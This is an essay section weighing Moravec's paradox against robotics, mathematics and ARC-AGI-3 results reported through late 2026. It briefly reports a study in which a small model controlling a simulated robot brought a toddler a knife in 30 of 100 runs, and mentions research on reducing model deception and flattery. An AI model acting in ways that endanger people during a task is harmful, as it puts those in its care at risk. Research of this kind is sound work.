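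These results count less against Narayanan's explanation of AI's limits than against his examples. He suggested that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers immediately, as in chess, and that legal reasoning lags because nobody can instantly grade a million legal arguments. Mathematical proofs can be checked by computer, and OpenAI published its proof in Lean, a language that makes this possible for each step. The success in mathematics therefore does not show that AI is equally good at law or at running a company.

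Research mathematics has also moved between his groups. In 1988 it was hard for both people and machines, so it would have counted against the paradox, but in 2026 it counts in favour. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI therefore depends partly on the year in which it is measured.

### What robots could do in late 2026

The clearest evidence for the argument comes from robots. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded the best robot they could find for each of 14 tasks (*Where Autonomy Works*).

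| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
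| Only fragments demonstrated | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots were usually 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain thought the main obstacle was getting robots to cope with new objects and places. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index put robots' success rate at real household tasks at only 12% in 2026.

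Progress since February has been quick but uneven. In September the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never entered. The robots had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed or fold towels, and any human intervention counted as a failure. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese report on the trials, gives 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%, with blind judging. Figure had trained the robots on the same three chores elsewhere. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports the company's caution that general humanoid robotics is not yet solved.

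A more surprising result, from November, came from a general-purpose AI model that commanded a robot arm directly (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*). Most recent robots run on models that engineers train specifically to control them. This one received no demonstrations, and it used camera images and revised its plan as it went. It succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts, nine at each of 12 tabletop tasks, while two leading specialised models succeeded in 49 and 30. When a book lay too flat to grip, the system first pushed it to the edge of the table.

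The system took an average of 280 seconds to complete a task, though, including 211 seconds of planning while the arm stood still. Bagherieh and colleagues call the approach "not yet practical". A person would finish most of these tasks in a few seconds, so the table still lists handling unfamiliar objects as unmatched.

In one task, the robot had to cover each cube with a cup and then uncover the yellow one, which requires remembering where a hidden object is. Human babies develop this ability in their first year or two. The general model succeeded in all nine attempts and the specialised models in none. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found the same weakness in a wider range of specialised models. None passed its tests of tracking a hidden object, because they cannot use what they saw earlier, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time at any task.

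Controlling a whole body is harder. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid after five practice attempts at each task. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and most could usually play a given tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

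Machines are less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. In *X2Real* (2026), one specialised model's success rate fell from 53.9% in conditions like those it was trained in to 34.3% in new ones. According to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), a system built on GPT-6 Astra did better in simulated kitchens it had not seen, completing 92.2% of simple tasks of familiar types but only 57.5% of unfamiliar tasks with several steps.

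In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that a model's behaviour in text can be a poor guide to its behaviour when controlling a robot. They gave Claude models everyday scenarios designed to expose failures, first as text and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always chose well in text, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and in 30 of 100 simulations the smallest model brought a toddler a knife. The paper also collects decades of predictions that household robots were about ten years away, and those whose dates have passed were too optimistic.

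### A forecast made in advance

People usually invoke the paradox after they know which machines worked. Erdil's forecasts are more useful because he published them, on 27 December 2024, before the outcomes were known. He based them on which abilities he thought natural selection had refined most and on how much training data was available. He expected AI to automate some kinds of work earlier than others, but gave no dates.

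| Work | Erdil's forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in mathematics | Early | Correct |
| Reasoning in scientific and AI research | Early | Correct where results are easy to measure |
| Software engineering | Early | Correct for writing code |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | No agreed test |
| Parts of senior management | Early | Too early to score |
| Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Late | Correct so far |

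The best evidence on whether machines can do research comes from AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, then proposed and tested training methods to make another model less deceptive or less prone to flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not help. However, Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks, so the result provides little evidence about research where progress is hard to measure.

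No robot replaces a mechanic, plumber or surgeon. In surgery, the closest result is a 2025 experiment at Johns Hopkins University in which a robot clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders with no surgeon moving its instruments. The organs were outside the body, so the robot didn't have to deal with breathing or bleeding. Rivière and Denain's findings on cables and furniture suggest that robots are further from replacing mechanics and plumbers.

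If we count three early forecasts (mathematics, research and software) and three late ones, Erdil put all six jobs in the right group. But the forecasts amount to a single prediction, that AI would automate intellectual desk work before skilled manual work, and a random guess would get that right half the time. If the forecasts were unrelated, a random guess would be right 5% of the time, because there are 20 ways to choose three early jobs from six.

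The trend was also visible when Erdil wrote. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced o3, a model with record scores in mathematics and programming. Erdil's forecast was clear and has held up, but someone who knew nothing about evolution and expected recent progress to continue would have made much the same one.

### Rival explanations

Several other explanations predict roughly the same order, and the best way to separate them from evolutionary age is to compare cases where age is the same.

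Evolutionary age cannot explain why machines matched people at arithmetic about 70 years before research mathematics, because the two have the same age in the table. Nor can it explain the 19-year gap between chess and Go, which are both board games. Go has far more possible moves in each position than chess, and programs played it badly until they learned how to judge positions by studying examples and playing against themselves.

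Computing hardware explains much of the delay in machine vision. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, but they needed graphics processors to put them to use and began using these only around 2012. Moravec could estimate without fossil dates that matching the retina would take far more computing power than the robots of his day had, so the delay would not have surprised him.

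*Training data* has the best experimental support. In its home trials, Figure compared two models with the same design and the same task-specific training. The one that had first learned from a large dataset of human behaviour succeeded 56% of the time, and the other 9%. The evolutionary age of a task such as making beds was the same for both models, so the data alone produced the sixfold improvement. However, the comparison comes from the company that sells the robots. Data also seems to matter for language. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models learn from 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

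The robot arm that ran on a general model complicates this explanation, because it beat models trained on many hours of robot demonstrations. Its advantage came from the general model's wider training. Bagherieh and colleagues ran the same control software with different models on a set of simulated tasks, and success rose from 35.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 82.8% with Opus 5.5. Training on other material can partly replace recordings of robots, so those recordings may be less essential than roboticists had assumed.

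Chess, programming and mathematics have *answers that a computer can check*, so an AI system can try millions of solutions and learn from those that work. Physical tasks are harder to check than they look. In one part of Bagherieh and colleagues' tests, the robot had done what the instruction asked in 44 of the 173 recorded failures, but the checking program wrongly rejected the result. Ease of checking does not explain everything, though. No computer can mark a conversation right or wrong, yet machines could hold a convincing one before they could do important mathematics.

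Robots learned to walk before they learned to handle objects, although both abilities are old in evolutionary terms, because walking is easier to simulate. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the layer of software that keeps the robot balanced learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Even if each ran at normal speed, an hour would provide 23 years of practice. Simulators model legs on floors well but are much worse at modelling fingers on cloth. Rivière and Denain add that moving around tolerates larger errors, because a robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course but can't grasp a glass if its reach is off by that much.

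*Investment* is the hardest to assess. Figure has committed $3.5 billion worth of computing to training its robots, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Money speeds up progress, but companies also spend most where they expect to succeed soon, so a task may attract heavy spending because it already looks easy.

Some evidence suggests that robots are limited more by their control than by their bodies. Salvador reports that buyers of the NEO home robot can ask a remote human expert to supervise chores it cannot manage alone. If a person can complete a chore by steering the robot remotely, its hands and cameras are good enough for that chore, and the robot lacks only the ability to control them itself.

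### Why age and data go together

The effect of training data is hard to separate from that of evolutionary age because people mostly write down what they had to learn. Mathematics, law and programming are recent, so nobody is born knowing them, and people have written many explanations and worked examples. People don't need written instructions for picking up a mug, and they could not put most of the information in their nerves and muscles into words. Recent abilities therefore tend to come with plenty of data and old ones with little, so age would seem to matter even if data alone decided the order in which machines acquired abilities.

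Statisticians call this confounding. The way around it is to look at abilities for which age and data point in different directions.

| | Plenty of recorded examples | Few recorded examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Recent** | Chess, programming, mathematics, conversation | Threading laces, assembling furniture |
| **Old** | Recognising faces and objects | Walking, handling unfamiliar objects |

Predictions based on an ability's age and on the amount of data available are the same for the top-left and bottom-right groups, which include most of the usual examples of the paradox. The predictions differ for the other two groups. Recognizing faces and objects are old abilities, but people had put billions of photographs online, many with captions, and machines matched people at both by 2015. Threading laces and assembling furniture are recent abilities, but people have recorded few detailed examples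 of the hand movements, and robots still do them badly. The amount of data is the better predictor in both groups. However, these groups contain only four abilities, and if a defender of the age explanation classed lacing and assembly as old hand skills, vision would be the only clear exception.

A defender can also argue that data is scarce for old abilities because they are old. Selection built them in so thoroughly that people don't need to teach them, so few records exist. Age would then indirectly cause the difficulty, and would remain a useful rule of thumb for guessing which abilities will be hard for machines.

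That version of the claim is plausible, but it gives up most of the transfer premise, because money can fix a lack of recordings however long evolution took to produce the ability. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app the company uses to collect recordings of people's everyday activity, after it tried to buy such data and found the supply too small and too uniform. By September 2026 the app was collecting about 35 minutes of new recordings every second, as much as 2,100 people would produce by recording continuously.

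## Can machines reason at human level without animal abilities?

AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, while no robot has a squirrel's everyday competence. This seems to count against the route premise, the claim that engineers must reach animal-level abilities before human-level ones. How much it does so depends on how strongly we read the premise. On a strong reading, no machine can do advanced human reasoning until engineers have built the equivalent of an animal. On a weaker reading, a machine might reason well in some fields but could not match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, as human-level AI must, without an animal's abilities too.

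### Why reasoning might need an animal underneath

Moravec thought conscious reasoning works only because older knowledge of the physical world supports it. Someone who reads that a glass fell off a table and the carpet got wet understands at once that the glass held liquid, although this doesn't follow from logic alone. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that people who cite the paradox cannot consistently call reasoning easy for machines, because open-ended problems require common sense, which they usually list as hard for machines. One of the essay's examples is IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that excelled in demonstrations but failed in real-world use.

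In 2023, Zador and many colleagues turned Moravec's idea into a research plan in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a machine must behave like a particular animal, rather than pass for a person in typed conversation as in the original test. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. In line with the argument from evolutionary time, they expected that matching animals' perception and movement would be most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human level would be much smaller.

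Such a test would be useful even if machines could reason at human level without animal abilities, because it would measure things that language models do badly. But the case for putting it first still depends on Moravec's claim about how people reason, and a machine might get the knowledge that supports reasoning some other way.

### Mathematicians without bodies

The results in mathematics count heavily against the strong reading. By July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. Its successor scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These models have some perception, since they can interpret images, but they didn't need a mammal's skill at moving through the world before they could do mathematics.

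A defender can reasonably reply that mathematics is a special case, because its rules are complete and it may need less common sense than law or running a company. But there are now fewer tasks a defender can cite as beyond machines. The AI agents that beat experienced researchers at devising training methods were doing less formal work than proving theorems, though their results were still easy to measure.

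People with disabilities also show that a reasoner can do without some animal abilities. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about age one, and in 1711 became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge. But he could still touch and move, and he had a brain that evolution had prepared for seeing, so we can't infer from his case how many of these abilities a machine could do without.

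### Animals and ghosts

The best reply for those who think human-level reasoning requires animal abilities is that language models relied on these abilities indirectly, by copying their results. People with bodies wrote nearly all of the text the models first learned from, and it contains many descriptions of physical events, such as glasses falling and carpets getting wet.

*Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) responds to Sutton's view that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the development of Tesla's self-driving software, gives the counterexample of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. The zebra would make little progress if it began by twitching its muscles at random and learning from the results, as a simple trial-and-error learner does.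 Evolution has already supplied most of its ability to run, and the zebra's own learning only adjusts it.

AI developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train a model to predict huge amounts of internet text, which is called pretraining. Karpathy calls it "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from nothing. He describes the resulting model as less like an animal than a ghost, an imperfect copy of what people have written. He thinks developers might gradually make these ghosts more like animals, or the two might stay as different as planes and birds.

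In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from the same month, Patel pressed Karpathy on the comparison between pretraining and evolution. Patel argued that the genome is too small to hold a brain's connections, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining supplies both. A model picks up facts, but it also develops general procedures, such as learning a new pattern from a few examples in a conversation. He suspects the facts get in the way, because models rely on them too much and cope badly with anything unlike what is on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

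If Karpathy is right, the success of language models does not show that reasoning is easy to build from nothing. Evolution may have done much of the difficult work by producing the people who wrote the training text. But the route premise is about what engineers have to do, and they could use that text without repeating the evolution behind it.

A stricter test would be a machine with neither a body nor human examples to copy. DeepMind's AlphaZero met that condition in 2017. It learned Go from the rules and games against itself, and it beat an earlier version of AlphaGo that had started from human games. So at least one kind of demanding reasoning requires neither a body nor human examples. Karpathy gives this result little weight because Go is simple and closed compared with the real world, and he says nobody has an algorithm that could learn everything there from experience.

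Karpathy himself once tried roughly the animal order, with learning to act coming before language. At OpenAI he worked on Universe, a project in which software agents were meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse by trial and error. They hardly ever did anything that earned a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, and Karpathy told Patel that "you have to get the language model first". Learning to act from what one sees is an animal ability, even though using a web browser is not, and in this case engineers got it to work only after they had language models.

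### Learning without preparation

Animals and people may still learn much faster than AI models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The models need far more examples, and they usually need someone to design rewards for them. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, largely by noticing when the driving is going badly. Sutskever did not think size alone would solve the problem, and he predicted that making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

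Evolution may explain why people can learn from less material than models need. Sutskever finds this plausible for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having seen little of the world. But evolution is a poor explanation for mathematics and programming. Our ancestors were not selected for writing software, yet people still learn it from far less material than a model needs. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning, rather than extensive built-in knowledge of each subject.

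Two other things could explain some of our speed without a better general method. First, a new skill can use parts of the brain that evolved for something else. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that reading takes over a region that evolved for recognising objects, and mathematics might similarly use our sense of space and quantity. Second, people invented mathematics and programming languages for other people to learn. Notations that nobody could master would have died out, so these subjects may suit human brains even if the brains never changed to suit them. Sutskever himself adds that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make the human advantage harder to copy.

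Sutskever and Moravec measure different things, which is why their arguments seem to conflict. Moravec said that people are bad at abstract thought because it is new. He compared finished performance, and by that measure a cheap calculator beats anyone at arithmetic. Sutskever compares how much practice it takes to become competent.

If Sutskever is right, the timing premise should be applied to the age of the learning method behind a skill, not the age of the skill itself. Programming is less than a century old, but the method people use to learn it is much older. If that method is mostly the one a mouse uses, then the last six million years added little, and a machine that learned as well as a mouse might be close to human level, as Brooks and Zador believe. But apes presumably have the mouse's method too, and the bonobo Kanzi, who grew up among people, did not learn what a child would.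 So some of the human advantage in learning is probably recent, though we can't tell how much from the date at which people began to do mathematics.

### Language models in an animal laboratory

Some researchers have tested AI systems on problems that psychologists use with animals. Animal-AI, released in 2019, is a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. A player has to reach green and yellow balls, which stand in for food, and avoid red areas that end the attempt. Its 900 tasks come in ten levels. In the first level, the player only has to go to visible food. In the eighth, it has to remember food that has gone out of sight, and in the tenth, it has to use objects as tools.

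In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena. They gave each model three attempts at each of 40 tasks, four from each level. At each turn, the model received a picture of the scene and wrote a short list of moves, such as turning 90 degrees and going forward ten units. In an earlier study, 59 children aged six to ten had played the same tasks.

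The models managed some of the first two levels and very little after that, and the children did better at every level. The ten best programs from a 2019 competition also did better than the models at most levels, although their makers had trained them for this arena. In a second experiment on the three easiest levels, showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

The result fits the idea that a model can write well about the physical world without being able to act in it. But the controls were awkward enough to explain some of the failures. A model saw nothing while it was moving, so it could turn all the way round and miss food to its side. Models often aimed slightly wrong and went just past the food. They were also limited to 30 lists of moves per attempt and, unlike the children, could not use what they learned in one task in the next. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge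 that trouble with steering may have hidden what the models understood.

These were also 2024 models. The general-purpose model that commanded a robot arm in November 2026 easily remembered where a cube was hidden, which is the kind of problem found in Animal-AI's eighth level.

Object permanence is the knowledge that a hidden object still exists, and some animals seem to have it almost from birth. Newly hatched chicks, for example, can work out which of two screens is large enough to hide something. Engineers are still trying to teach object permanence to programs that generate video. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released 1.5 million training examples for this purpose, along with a 300-question exam on which people rated 14 video models. The need for such a large collection suggests that training on ordinary video has not been enough.

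### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar situation for itself. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it allowed only knowledge that people have from early childhood: that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be inside or outside others, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. It left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. The Foundation tried each candidate game on ten members of the public and considered including it only if at least two of them solved it completely.

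The score depends on how few moves a player needs. For each level, it is

(moves a typical successful person needed ÷ moves the machine needed)².

A machine that takes 100 moves to finish a level that takes a person 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. Levels it never finishes count as zero. This standard is hard even for people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

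| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (best of four models) | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The model that scored 7.8% in July had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture. It could do research mathematics before it could play a simple game that ordinary people solve in minutes. Children acquire such abilities in the opposite order, which is also the order that the strong reading of the route premise predicts.

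Part of the trouble was that the set-up at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The adapted set-up in the table makes the same changes. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) stresses that the perfect score in November came only with this help. Constantin (2026) made the same complaint about the 99.9% score in September, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

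The complaint is fair if we want to compare models under identical conditions, but the effect of memory also bears on the route premise. Keeping track of what you were just trying to do is an old ability that any hunting animal needs. These games evidently need it too, so Moravec was right that reasoning depends on some older abilities. But engineers supplied this one by changing two settings, without having to build an animal's other abilities. Those changes don't explain all the progress, because scores on the standard set-up also rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months.

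ARC-AGI-3 also bears on Sutskever's claim because it measures how much experience a player needs to learn something new. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to the launch-day figures in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five of its figures soon afterwards, so these may have changed. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

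So less than a year after Sutskever's interview, a model could learn some new tasks from less experience than a person needs. But Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses. Astra also didn't store what it learned in one game in its network for later use, whereas a person would retain it.

The ARC-AGI-3 games test very little of what an animal does. Nothing moves until the player does, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the model can receive the grid as text. The Foundation made perception easy because it wanted to test reasoning. A squirrel, by contrast, has to judge a swaying branch in mid-leap. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a machine can explore, guess at a goal and plan without animal-level perception or movement, but it is not evidence that the machine could cope in a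 forest.

### Robots that learned language first

Roboticists have also begun to use machine reasoning to produce the older animal abilities. With SayCan, a 2022 Google system, a person could tell a robot about a spilled drink. A language model rated how useful each of the robot's skills would be, and a second program rated how likely each was to work at that moment. The robot chose the skill with the highest combined rating. In a mock kitchen, it planned a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried one out successfully 74% of the time.

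The robot's movements in SayCan were separate skills that engineers had trained beforehand. For RT-2, in 2023, Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from images and text on the web and trained it further on recordings of robots. The researchers wrote each movement as a string of numbers so that the model itself could produce movements in the same way as words. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. When told to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur, although the robot recordings had never covered extinction.

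RT-2 applied the movements in its robot recordings to new situations, but it learned no new movements from the web. Language and images helped it recognise things and understand what people wanted, but not judge how hard to squeeze. Later systems follow the same pattern. The general-purpose model that commanded the robot arm planned well but acted slowly, and the software that keeps Figure's humanoids balanced did not learn from text.

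Even this partial help is some evidence against the route premise. If reasoning depended on perception and movement, engineers would have had to build those first and add language later. Instead they built a model of language and images, and used it to make robots more competent. Each ability can apparently support the other, so engineers can start with whichever is easier to build.

### What a defender can still hold

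The weaker reading of the route premise still holds. A machine that cannot work out why a pipe is leaking by looking and feeling around it does not match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, even if it is very good at mathematics. But this is nearly true by definition, because the tasks that human-level AI must perform include some that animals also perform.

The argument from evolutionary time could reach a true conclusion for the wrong reason. Suppose that machines come to match people at all desk work first, and that perception and movement come last. Animal-level and human-level AI would then arrive together. Most of the work would have come before animal-level AI, and the gap between the two would be tiny, as the argument concludes. But the gap would be small because engineers had already dealt with reasoning, not because reasoning was easy to add to an artificial animal. Anyone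 waiting for a robot squirrel as a warning that human-level AI was near would have missed most of the progress.

A defender could argue that, in open-ended reasoning, a machine that learned about the world from text may keep making mistakes about things people rarely write down, and may not reliably run a company or a laboratory until it can learn by acting. Machines' successes so far don't rule this out, because nearly all of them are in fields where results are easy to check. If machines kept improving at mathematics but stalled at open-ended work until they learned from physical experience, that would be good evidence for the claim. If they became reliable at such work while robots were still clumsy, little would support the premise except its definition.

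A defender of the claim can also shift it from movement to learning. Sutskever told Patel that a person is not a finished general intelligence either, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and depend on learning throughout their lives. The superintelligence he has in mind is like a very able 15-year-old who could learn any job. Animals also learn throughout their lives, so a defender could say that engineers have to match this animal ability first, and that sight and limbs are secondary. That would be a serious proposal about AI, close to Sutton's, but it would abandon the original ranking, in which perception and movement were the hard part.
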